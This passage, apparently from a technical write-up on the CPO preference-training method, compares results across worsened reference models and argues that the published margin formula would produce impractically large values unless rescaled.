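CPO did much better with each of the worsened references, but it still scored below the 34.0% it reached with the original reference and the same AI judge. The training sets also shrank as the reference got worse, so fewer comparisons may explain part of the decline.

The published formula may not explain CPO's advantage. The margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x). If the preferred response has 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, the first term alone is about 10³⁰. A margin that large would give every pair almost the same weight in training, so the tested version presumably rescales these probabilities.
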